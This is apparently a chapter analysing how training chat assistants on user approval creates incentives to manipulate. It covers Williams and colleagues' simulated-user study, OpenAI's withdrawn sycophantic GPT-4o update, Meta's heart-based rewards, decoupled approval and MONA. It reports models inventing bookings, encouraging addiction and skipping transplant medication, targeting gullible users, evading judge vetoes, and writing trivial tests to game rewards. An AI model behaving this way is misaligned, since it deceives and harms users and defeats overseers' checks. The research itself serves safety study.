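Training a chat assistant on people's ratings resembles Carroll and colleagues' final reward, because a reply can influence how people rate it. Researchers have trained language models on the approval of simulated users, including some who approve of harmful answers, to see what the models learn.

### How a reply earns its rating

Imagine a woman who asks an assistant to book a restaurant table. The assistant contacts the booking system and receives either a confirmation or an error message, which she can't see. It then writes a reply. She reads it, comes to believe that she does or doesn't have a table, and rates the reply. In a causal influence diagram, this gives the path

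$$\text{reply} \rightarrow \text{user's belief} \rightarrow \text{rating} \rightarrow \text{reward}$$

The assistant can also raise the rating by improving the user's mood with flattery or reassurance. The actual booking can affect the rating only through what the assistant writes, because she won't find out whether she has a table until she gets to the restaurant.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that she gives 8 out of 10 if she believes she has a table and 3 if she believes she doesn't. When the booking succeeds and the assistant truthfully says so, it gets 8. If the reply stayed the same but she believed what a report of failure would have led her to believe, the rating would drop to 3. By Everitt and colleagues' definition, the assistant therefore has an instrumental control incentive on her belief. It has the same incentive when the booking fails and it falsely reports success, because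 the two ratings are again 8 and 3.

The path criterion therefore can't distinguish honest help from deception, even with all the numbers filled in. To tell them apart, an investigator has to compare the reply with the record of the booking. This comparison requires no user baseline, but no such record exists for many questions people ask an assistant. Removing the path would also remove the reward for honest help, as it did in Sahbane and colleagues' reporting game.

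A short horizon doesn't remove the path from influencing the user to higher reward here, as it did for a feed rewarded one click at a time. The user reads the reply before she rates it, so the reply can influence her and her rating within a single step.

A reply can also raise later ratings by changing how the same person judges future replies. Developers can remove the incentive to do this by using each round of ratings to train a new model from scratch, so that no model is rewarded for having changed its raters. But a convincing false reply still gets a high rating at the time, and the new model learns from that rating.

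The mildest behaviour this kind of reward encourages is sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to tell people what they want to hear even when that is inaccurate or against their interests. A sycophantic model might agree with a user's mistaken opinion or praise a weak poem because the user wrote it. Researchers had found sycophancy in language models by 2022, but it was unclear how much came from training on human feedback and how much from the text models are first trained on.

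### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on users' approval could produce worse behaviour than sycophancy. They had in mind the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat products. Companies can collect this feedback for free, and OpenAI used some of it in the ChatGPT update that it withdrew in April 2025.

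The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model held conversations with simulated users, and a second language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 as the user would. They took the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones. They then updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that needs only examples labelled good or bad, and began the next round with the updated model.

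The conversations covered four kinds of use:

- **Therapy-talk.** The user describes a temptation, such as drinking, gambling or theft, and asks what to do. The researchers instructed the rating model that this user wanted encouragement to go ahead.
- **Booking-assistance.** The user asks for a flight, hotel, table or event ticket. The booking tool always returns an error that the user can't see, and the rating model's instructions included "The user doesn't like errors."
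- **Action-advice.** The user is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as skipping medication. A language model estimates how likely the reply makes it that the user will go ahead. Users who do so always enjoy the experience at first, which can raise their rating of the next reply.
- **Political-questions.** The user asks for the model's opinion in words that hint at their own, and prefers replies that match their ideology.

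Williams and colleagues call a user "gameable" if harmful replies can get positive feedback from them. In the first experiments, all the users were gameable. The average rating rose in every environment:

| Environment | Rating before training | Rating after training | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | 4.3 | 8.6 | To encourage the harmful behaviour |
| Booking-assistance | 2.9 | 8.3 | To hide the error, often by inventing a booking |
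| Action-advice | 8.4 | 9.5 | To play down the risks of the harmful action |
| Political-questions | 6.8 | 9.6 | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one booking conversation, a couple wanted a table at a rooftop restaurant for their anniversary. The reservation system was down, but the trained model congratulated them and confirmed a table for two at 7:30 PM. In a therapy-talk conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was considering taking medication from work to sell. The model praised the plan and suggested how to avoid getting caught. In an action-advice conversation, the model encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection.

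These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, which surprised Williams and colleagues. The original model had behaved acceptably in almost all conversations, apart from some action-advice ones, and new behaviour could arise under their method only through random variation in the replies. They saw similar results with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

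The researchers needed a different reference in each environment to decide what counted as harm. In booking-assistance, a judge could compare the reply with the tool's error message. In therapy-talk and political-questions, they used another language model to judge how harmful each reply was. In action-advice, they counted how often users took the harmful action before and after training, so the untrained model served as a reference policy. None of these checks required a record of how a user's preferences had changed.

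The users' standards for rating replies also stayed fixed. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to what people want. Action-advice comes closest to user tampering, because the first reply can lead to a higher rating later by changing what the user does and how they feel. The experiments do not show a model gradually reshaping anyone's preferences. Training on conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and produced no more harm than training on one or two steps.

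### Two gameable users in a hundred

Most people who tell a therapist about an addiction probably don't want encouragement to continue, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy-talk experiment with only 2% of users gameable. The rating model treated the rest as wanting advice against the harmful behaviour.

Each conversation began with notes about the user, like the memory feature of a commercial assistant. The notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and other users as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% of users who were gameable, while giving appropriate advice to nearly all the others.

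One example uses two versions of a restaurant owner called Mateo, who has been shouting at his staff and his wife and asks for help. The notes on the two versions differ only in his character traits. When Mateo is receptive to feedback, the model offers to help him explore the causes of his anger, but when he believes the chatbot's advice is infallible, the same model tells him to yell at his staff and wife more often.

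The word "gullible" in the notes is slightly misleading, because these users don't change their minds in response to what the chatbot tells them, at least in how they rate it. They consistently reward encouragement and nothing else, so the notes label the kind of reply that earns a high rating. In a follow-up experiment with equal numbers of gameable and non-gameable users, the only clue to a user's type was whether they liked red or blue, and the model learned the pattern even faster. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first.

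Other follow-ups used no notes. When gameable users' first messages differed only subtly from other users', the model had trouble telling the two groups apart from one message but did better after a second. When the first messages were identical, it had to rely entirely on the user's next reply. In these two versions, it behaved harmfully in about 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

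### Why averages and benchmarks missed it

A developer who looked only at average ratings would have seen good results. The first two columns below give the average therapy-talk ratings that Williams and colleagues report for each group. The last column is calculated from those ratings for a population in which 2% of users are gameable.

| Model | Gameable users | Other users | Average with 2% gameable |
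|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 | 6.74 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 | 7.13 |
| Trained with only gameable users | 8.61 | 1.42 | 1.56 |

Training with 2% gameable users raises the overall average rating by about 0.39. Roughly 0.34 of this comes from other users, who rate their answers slightly higher than before, and only 0.04 comes from the gameable ones. Reading conversations at random might not reveal the problem either. A sample of 100 would contain two gameable users on average and none about 13% of the time.

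Standard tests also missed most of the manipulation. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy benchmarks and one toxicity benchmark on the trained models, with higher scores being worse on all three. The first measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions shifts when the user suggests an answer. The second measures how much its feedback on a poem, argument or maths solution depends on the user's opinion of the work or on who wrote it. The third measures the share of unfinished sentences for which at least one of the model's 25 completions is toxic.

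| Model | Quiz sycophancy | Feedback sycophancy | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-talk, all gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Booking-assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Action-advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political-questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

On all three tests, the model that learned to invent bookings scores exactly the same as before training, and the one that targeted 2% of users scores slightly better. The test questions contain none of the character traits that trigger the second model's harmful behaviour, so the tests don't elicit it. Researchers use the term "backdoor" for behaviour that appears only after a particular cue. Attackers usually plant backdoors deliberately, but this one arose from ordinary feedback.

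When Williams and colleagues put the action-advice model in the booking environment, where it had never trained, it consistently claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. The behaviours were therefore not strictly confined to the environments where they were learned, and such confinement does not fully explain why the benchmarks missed the problem. A language model acting as judge could detect blatant harm in therapy-talk and political-questions, but it often missed subtler harm in the other two environments. It also needed conversations like those used in training, which usually only the developer has.

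### What an incentive check would have predicted

A developer who drew the diagram before training would have found the path through the user's belief. The diagram would also have shown that a false booking confirmation could earn the same rating as a true one, because users can't see whether the booking worked.

The targeting of gameable users was also predictable. An instrumental control incentive depends on what the system observes, which here includes the notes about the user. The reply that gets the most reward from a gameable user is the same whether such users make up 2% of the population or all of it. Williams and colleagues similarly note that a model can maximise this reward only by treating gameable users differently from the rest. An incentive check can therefore reveal a risk to a small group of users that would not show up in an average.

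To predict harm, the developer would also have to know that some users rate harmful replies more highly and that the notes identify them. This is knowledge about users that no diagram contains, although it isn't a user baseline, because it doesn't concern what anyone believed or wanted earlier. The same diagram would also describe an assistant whose users all reward honest advice.

The check also couldn't have predicted whether training would find the harmful replies, how quickly, or in what form. That took an experiment.

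Carroll (2024) argues in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, that information about a particular user lets a model exploit that user's weaknesses. Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it. But it can still learn to exploit weaknesses that nearly all raters share, such as being unable to see whether a tool call worked.

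### Attempts to prevent the harm

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round, using examples from Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's SafeRLHF. Both are public collections of human judgements about helpful and harmless replies. Harmful behaviour in therapy-talk fell only slightly, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data. The benchmark scores improved much more. Scores for a therapy-talk model trained with HH-RLHF data fell to 0.06, 0.24 and 0.04, all better than before training, so a developer relying on the benchmarks would have concluded that the model had become safer.

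They then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to veto harmful conversations before the model could learn from them as good examples. They tried four versions:

- The judge decided whether the assistant's replies were harmful.
- It made the same decision using a long list of principles.
- It rated harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded anything above 2.
- It made the simple yes-or-no decision, and the researchers added the vetoed conversations to the bad examples instead of discarding them.

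These vetoes often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting, and using the third and fourth together didn't combine their benefits. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the judge removed most of the blatantly harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In action-advice and booking-assistance, the judge missed many harmful examples.

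The most telling result came from booking assistance, where the model, with a veto in place, stopped inventing bookings and learned to talk users out of making them. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but worried that reading subtitles would be tiring. After the tool failed, the model didn't mention the error, but agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer before buying a pass. The researchers had shown the judge all the tool's messages and told it that hiding an error was a form of deception, but this did little to help.

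The diagram shows why the veto didn't remove the incentive. The judge's verdict depends on the reply and affects what the model learns, so it adds a second path alongside the one through the user. The model can do well in training with any reply that pleases the user and gets past the judge. Carroll compares blocking such behaviours one at a time to "whack a mole", in which each new form may be harder to detect. The same would apply to an AI helper that advises human raters. The helper makes deception harder, but a model could still earn higher ratings by misleading both the helper and the raters.

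At the talk, someone asked whether developers could train a model to identify gameable users and exclude their ratings. Carroll thought the idea might have merit, since the trained models could sometimes name the traits that made a user gameable. Excluding these ratings would remove the reward for targeting the identified users, but it wouldn't help with false bookings, where every user is gameable.

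Asking the model to reason in writing before it replied didn't help much either. Williams and colleagues tried this with a therapy-talk model trained on users of whom 10% were gameable. In its reasoning about one gameable user, the model planned to leave out the negative consequences of his addiction and justified this as helping him feel worthy and hopeful. When the same man was given non-gameable traits, it planned to warn him about relapsing. On Ward and colleagues' account of intention, the first plan looks like evidence that the model intended to manipulate him. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its reply. The researchers had also prompted the model to keep questioning its own motives, because its reasoning was otherwise vague.

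### How far simulated users support the conclusion

Williams and colleagues designed their simulation to reward harmful replies, much as Evans and Kasirzadeh built polarisation into theirs. The rating model in the Williams study gave high marks for encouragement because its instructions described a user who wanted encouragement. The researchers also told the booking assistant in its prompt that users wouldn't know about an error unless it mentioned one. In reality, booking tools don't fail every time, as they did in the simulation, and skipping medication doesn't always feel good. The experiments show that training on such rewards can undo a model's earlier safety training, even with a simple method, but they don't measure how often real users reward harmful replies.

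The 2% result makes the simulation's assumptions easier to accept because only a small minority of users need to reward harm. The model must also be able to identify those users, and the experiment's notes made this easy by clearly separating the two groups. The follow-ups with subtler clues used equal numbers of each group rather than a 2% minority.

A rough calculation compares the average therapy-talk ratings of the untrained model's replies with those of the model trained only on gameable users. The second model's harmful replies get higher ratings on average only if the chance that a user is gameable exceeds about 55%. If 2% of users are gameable, a clue would have to be about 60 times as common among them as among everyone else to raise the chance that far. An explicit note in the assistant's memory might be that informative, but a slightly wistful tone in a first message probably isn't.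 Targeting a small minority therefore seems most plausible in products that store detailed information about their users.

The false booking case requires fewer assumptions, since hardly any user can see a hidden error message. Its timing is doubtful, because the simulated users rate the reply immediately, before they could find out that the restaurant has no reservation for them. Feedback given in hindsight would expose this lie, though it raises other problems.

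Some evidence comes from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a user study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to convince evaluators that wrong answers were right. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. Nobody has shown that this training caused those cases. Testing the full procedure on real users would be expensive and, in settings such as addiction, hard to justify ethically.

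### Incentives described in a prompt

The incentive in these experiments came from training, and the therapy assistant's prompt did not mention ratings. Developers also describe incentives to models they have already trained, with lines such as "user satisfaction is your primary metric". Such a line does not change the training, but it may affect what the model does.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested this on six language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, without training any of them. The study ran 13,590 scenarios across six tasks and varied the incentive, whether the prompt permitted manipulation, and how hard it was to succeed honestly.

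In the bargaining task, two copies of a model split 100 tokens in proportion to how much each claims to value them, so an agent that exaggerates gets more. The researchers subtracted a penalty of 0, 80 or 250 from the payoff for misstating the true value. At 80, lying at best breaks even, and at 250 it always leaves the agent worse off. Five of the six models almost stopped lying at the highest penalty. Llama 3.3 70B, the only one that doesn't reason at length before answering, barely changed its behaviour.

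In four other tasks, the prompt only described the model's performance measure, in stronger or weaker terms. A seller, for instance, might be told that its performance wasn't tracked or that each sale earned it 100 points. Zaman and colleagues found that the average effect was small. The slope of manipulation against incentive strength was between 0.010 and 0.079 in these tasks, compared with 0.250 in bargaining. They conclude that incentives change behaviour when they are built into the payoffs but are "inert" when a prompt only states them.

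The bargaining result is convincing, but the general conclusion is less so. The sixth task, in which one member of a committee favours a particular candidate, had a slope of 0.181. Zaman and colleagues count its incentive as built in, although it too consisted only of sentences about how the model's performance would be measured. They also caution that the sizes of slopes can't be compared directly between tasks, which weakens the general conclusion because it relies on such a comparison. There were also differences between models that the averages don't show. In a task where the model sorted someone's emails, the stated incentive had slopes of about 0.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 but close to zero for the other four models.

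Even the bargaining penalty was only a rule stated in the models' prompt. The experiment measures how trained models respond to a description of payoffs, which is useful to know before deploying them as negotiators, but it can't show what earlier training rewarded. A model might ignore a sentence about user satisfaction in its prompt and still flatter people because flattery earned high ratings in training.

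Deleting that sentence from the prompt wouldn't remove the behaviour, and forbidding it might not either. Williams and colleagues' booking prompt told the assistant not to give any ticket details unless a tool call had succeeded, but the model still learned to invent them.

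## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that it had trained partly on real users' approval, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. The company published two posts about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May. They describe how OpenAI had changed the training reward and which checks the new model had passed.

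### Release and rollback

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April and finished it the next day. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that when someone jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot answered that the idea had potential.

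Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### The added reward

OpenAI first trains its chat models to imitate good answers, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals shape the final model. The April update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

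Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory does so broadly. It did not say what the primary signal was or how much weight each signal had.

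Two changes that look harmless separately can combine badly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 6. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give the honest reply 5 points and the flattering one 8, but count half as much as the primary signal. The honest reply scores higher, 10.5 to 10. If memory then helps the model tailor its flattery, raising the flattering reply's user rating to 10, the flattering reply scores higher, 11 to 10.5. With memory but no user ratings, the honest reply would have stayed ahead, 8 to 6. OpenAI often tests adjustments independently before combining them, and both changes in this example would have passed.

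The first post gives a simpler explanation, that OpenAI "focused too much on short-term feedback". It also describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a routine part of training, whereas the second post calls it an additional signal in this update. Both descriptions could be true if OpenAI had previously used this feedback differently or given it less weight, but the company hasn't explained the discrepancy.

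Outsiders also suspected the system prompt. According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the original prompt, which told the model to "match the user's vibe". In its posts, OpenAI attributes the problem to training, although it lists better system prompts among the fixes. If the prompt contributed, a review of the reward alone would have missed that cause.

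### What the checks measured

OpenAI describes four kinds of check before release:

| Check | What it covered | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Test sets for maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results, including on behaviour |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide | No separate result given |
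| Expert testers | How the model seemed in extended use | Some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| A/B tests | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |

The first three of these checks looked at the model's answers and the fourth at how users reacted to them, so none examined the incentive. OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks, even though its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy.

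The A/B tests were a poor check on the added reward because they counted the same kind of click as the reward did. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up should do well on that measure whether it gives better answers or just flatters people. Using A/B tests to choose which model to release also creates a separate incentive. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the winning candidate, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

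Accounts differ on whether testers warned OpenAI about sycophancy. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag it, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Perhaps OpenAI didn't count that discussion as part of formal testing. It acknowledges that it launched the model because users reacted well to it, despite the testers' misgivings, and that this was the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, considered that decision the biggest mistake.

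### Would a review have flagged the thumbs?

The new signal rewarded replies that earned a thumbs-up, so the model could increase its reward by influencing the user's beliefs or mood. A reviewer can identify this incentive knowing only that people read an answer before they rate it. The reviewer can then ask what besides a good answer might earn a thumbs-up, and flattery is an obvious candidate. This requires no user baseline, so a review of the objective could have flagged the signal before anyone trained the model.

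Paid raters create a similar incentive, but they usually judge answers to somebody else's question. A ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down is judging an answer to their own question, which may be about their business plan or a quarrel they are having. The AI newsletter Interconnects infers that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answer. Memory gives the model more information about the user, like the character notes in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

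Flattery could also change how people rate later replies. OpenAI describes a process that rates individual responses, so this change would affect training more slowly, through later rounds of data. There is no evidence that the April model changed anyone's standards, and detecting such a change would require a baseline of how users rated replies before.

A careless reviewer could miss even the direct path. OpenAI hasn't said whether it rewarded the model with predicted clicks, as RLHF usually does with predicted ratings. If it did, no live user affected the reward during training, so a diagram of that stage alone would pass the path check, like the feed with the frozen click predictor. But the predictor would have been trained on clicks that users made after reading replies, and if flattery had pleased those users, it would have learned to reward flattery. The diagram therefore has to include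 how the developers collected the feedback.

### How strong is the effect?

OpenAI could fairly object that a reviewer would flag nearly any approval signal, including ratings from experts. The reviewer would also have flagged earlier updates that caused much less trouble, and no one could have determined from the flag whether this update was safe to release.

Meta's experience supports the objection. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe training a chatbot on the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply in the Meta AI app. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one. The researchers trained a model on a million examples to predict hearts, and used its predictions as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They kept the weights on those two at 0.7 and 0.3, varied the weight on hearts, and compared the resulting chatbots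 on at least a million real prompts each:

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The last two rows have the same causal diagram, so the researchers had to train both models to find out that one lost four times as much helpfulness as the other. Even with a million prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from under 1% to nearly 19%. The 28% gain is 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies.

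The table also shows an effect that wouldn't be obvious from the arrows. Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model trained with the highest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye to people who hadn't finished. Both heart-trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. OpenAI also rewarded user approval, but ChatGPT's tone team saw the opposite behavior in HH and complained that it was too eager to keep the conversation going.

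Inspecting the feedback data can reveal some of this without a live test. Han and colleagues noticed that their predictor sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely send hearts when a chatbot turns them down. A simple filter barely helped, so they relied on the safety reward to compensate. Across ten earlier models, the predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the real rate of hearts. It therefore predicted approval well, but that doesn't establish whether the approved answers were good for people.

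Optimizing against a model of preferences can increase or decrease sycophancy. In one experiment in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), training against a model of people's preferences increased sycophancy in answers and feedback but had no clear effect on mimicry, a third form. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) reports a decrease when researchers generated several answers and kept the one that a preference-trained reward model scored highest. The more answers they generated, the less sycophantic the chosen feedback became. That reward model was trained only on synthetic preferences, which may explain the difference, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users.

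The reward may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in several model families. The largest increase generally came from supervised fine-tuning, the stage where a model learns to imitate example answers, although on one measure the fine-tuned models were less sycophantic than the raw text models they started from. Still, a developer who reviews only the rewards could overlook the effect of supervised fine-tuning.

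*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) includes a prompt that would make the review less crude. It asks a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely the trained model is to become more sycophantic if the judge over-weights a particular value in its reward. It also asks for the causal pathway and whether a model could satisfy the value without being sycophantic. That last question matters for thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback because useful answers also earn a thumbs-up, and OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Even a high rating is a guess about what training will do, but it would have given OpenAI a reason to measure the added signal's effect by training versions with and without it and testing both for sycophancy.

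### What OpenAI changed, and what it has disclosed since

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would change how it checks models before release. It planned to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests looked good, and offer an optional early testing phase for some releases.

OpenAI has disclosed much less about the reward. In its first post, it promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when collecting and using feedback. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, says the company "changed how we use feedback" but doesn't explain how. It also says OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which the company treats as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, though people also return to things they depend on. OpenAI doesn't say that return visits are part of the training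 reward. But if long-term satisfaction is part of it, the longer horizon could reward slower ways of changing users.

Reports based on interviews with staff suggest that users' approval had shaped GPT-4o well before April. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version that OpenAI restored was one of those that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called "too sycophant-y". The blogger ziyunli, in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report about a method known internally as "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this method improved little on science or reasoning tests, and some staff warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe. If these reports are right, the rollback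 withdrew one model but did not remove users' approval from the training reward.

The same Journal report, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), describes a December 2025 memo in which Altman asked employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". The reporters took these signals to include one-click feedback. A person who had worked on GPT-4o told them that training on user feedback had produced a "wow" increase in daily users, which would help explain why the company wanted to keep using such feedback.

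OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. It gave declining traffic as the reason, but The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a Journal report that officials had also struggled to contain the model's potential for harm. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI told users that, in developing the later models GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, it had considered feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI may have used this feedback as a training signal or only to make a design decision.

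In October 2025, OpenAI reported results from new tests for emotional reliance and mental health. A year later, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* relayed OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 had reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. However, OpenAI doesn't seem to have disclosed whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings still count towards the reward, or how much.

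## Approval of single steps and feedback given in hindsight

ChatGPT users often click thumbs-up before they know whether the advice was good. Developers can change when someone judges a reply and how much of the future the judgement covers. Two reward designs from January 2025 do this in nearly opposite ways. In one, an overseer judges each step without seeing its consequences. In the other, the judge waits until the consequences are known or a simulator has produced them.

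### Rating an action the system didn't take

Both designs have a forerunner in decoupled approval, which Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind developed in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). They imagine a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are. The assistant may learn to make the user easier to satisfy, for instance by turning them into someone who gives high ratings. To prevent this, the system draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out one and asks for a rating of the other, and training uses only that rating.

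Suppose, with invented numbers, that a useful reply deserves a 7 and a charming but useless one a 4. Reading the charming reply puts the user in such a good mood that they add 5 points to whatever they rate next. If they rate the reply they just read, the charming one wins 9 to 7. With decoupling, the reply they read is chosen independently of the one they rate, so the good mood raises both replies' ratings equally on average and the useful reply stays 3 points ahead. Uesato and colleagues prove that this kind of tampering, which shifts every rating by the same amount, then has no effect on the average training update for one standard algorithm.

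The researchers tested the method in a 3D game where an agent collects apples. The game stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes. An agent trained one step at a time on approval of its own actions tampered in 18%. Decoupling reduced this to 6%, the same as for an agent whose training feedback never passed through the blocks.

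The proof doesn't cover what Uesato and colleagues call "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise only their own ratings. Suppose the charming reply adds 5 points to ratings of charming replies and nothing to others. If the system sends charming replies a fraction $p$ of the time, their average rating is $4 + 5p$. Once $p$ exceeds 0.6, they outscore the useful replies and decoupling fails. Persuasion often works this way, since a good argument for a plan improves people's opinion of that plan in particular.

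Decoupled approval doesn't require a record of what the user used to be like, because it compares two ratings that the same user gives in the same state. If earlier conversations have already changed the user's standards, both ratings reflect the new standards.

### An overseer's forecast instead of later reward

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses reward hacking that takes several steps. Reward hacking occurs when a system gets a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Developers usually deal with it by noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward, which fails if nobody can recognise the behaviour as bad.

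The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". MONA takes the later rewards that an action would normally get credit for and replaces them with an overseer's forecast:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \left[ r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \right]$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in situation $s_i$, and the approval $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can be a person, a model trained on people's ratings or a research team, but the approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action.

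In the first toy feed, converting a moderate reader loses 0.2 clicks a day at first but gains clicks later. Under MONA, the feed's reward is today's clicks plus an editor's approval, so it learns to show partisan items only if the editor's approval of them is more than 0.2 higher than her approval of ordinary ones. An editor who cares about her readers won't rate partisan items that much higher. But she might if the company has asked her to forecast clicks and she knows that converted readers click more. MONA therefore prevents the feed from learning a long-term strategy whose value the overseer doesn't see, but it doesn't stop an overseer from approving manipulation.

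### Which paths MONA cuts

Farquhar and colleagues use the path criterion for instrumental control incentives to prove that a system trained this way has a control incentive on the situation its action immediately produces and on the two rewards for that action, but not on later situations or rewards. An ordinary system has a control incentive on all of these. They also point out that Everitt and colleagues' feed, which is rewarded for predicted clicks, is a special case of MONA that keeps the approval and removes the real clicks.

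For a chat assistant, a natural step is one reply. Suppose an assistant could use its first few replies to make a user dependent on it, so that the user rates later replies more generously. Ordinary training over the whole conversation would give the early replies credit for the later ratings, but MONA wouldn't. The same applies to Williams and colleagues' action-advice conversations, where encouraging a harmful action could improve the user's rating of the next reply.

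Under MONA, a reply can still win approval by changing what the approver believes. A false booking confirmation, for example, is rewarded if the approver believes it. Farquhar and colleagues say that a system still has an incentive to make a human rater think an action will turn out well, and that MONA can't solve sycophancy. They defend the design by arguing that single deceptive steps are usually easier to detect than long strategies. Developers are supposed to make each step small enough to judge accurately.

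A system can still manipulate users after the incentive to do so has been removed. A myopic system can happen to reach a position where a harmful strategy brings immediate reward. Krueger and colleagues' experiments also showed that selecting among myopic systems can favour behaviour that brings reward later.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

The researchers tried MONA in three environments, two of which used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model and lasted two steps. In those two, both training methods used the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether the first step also got credit for the second step's reward.

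In the programming task, the model writes test cases for a problem and then writes code that has to pass them. Another model scores the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It got a high measured reward but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward but did better on those tests.

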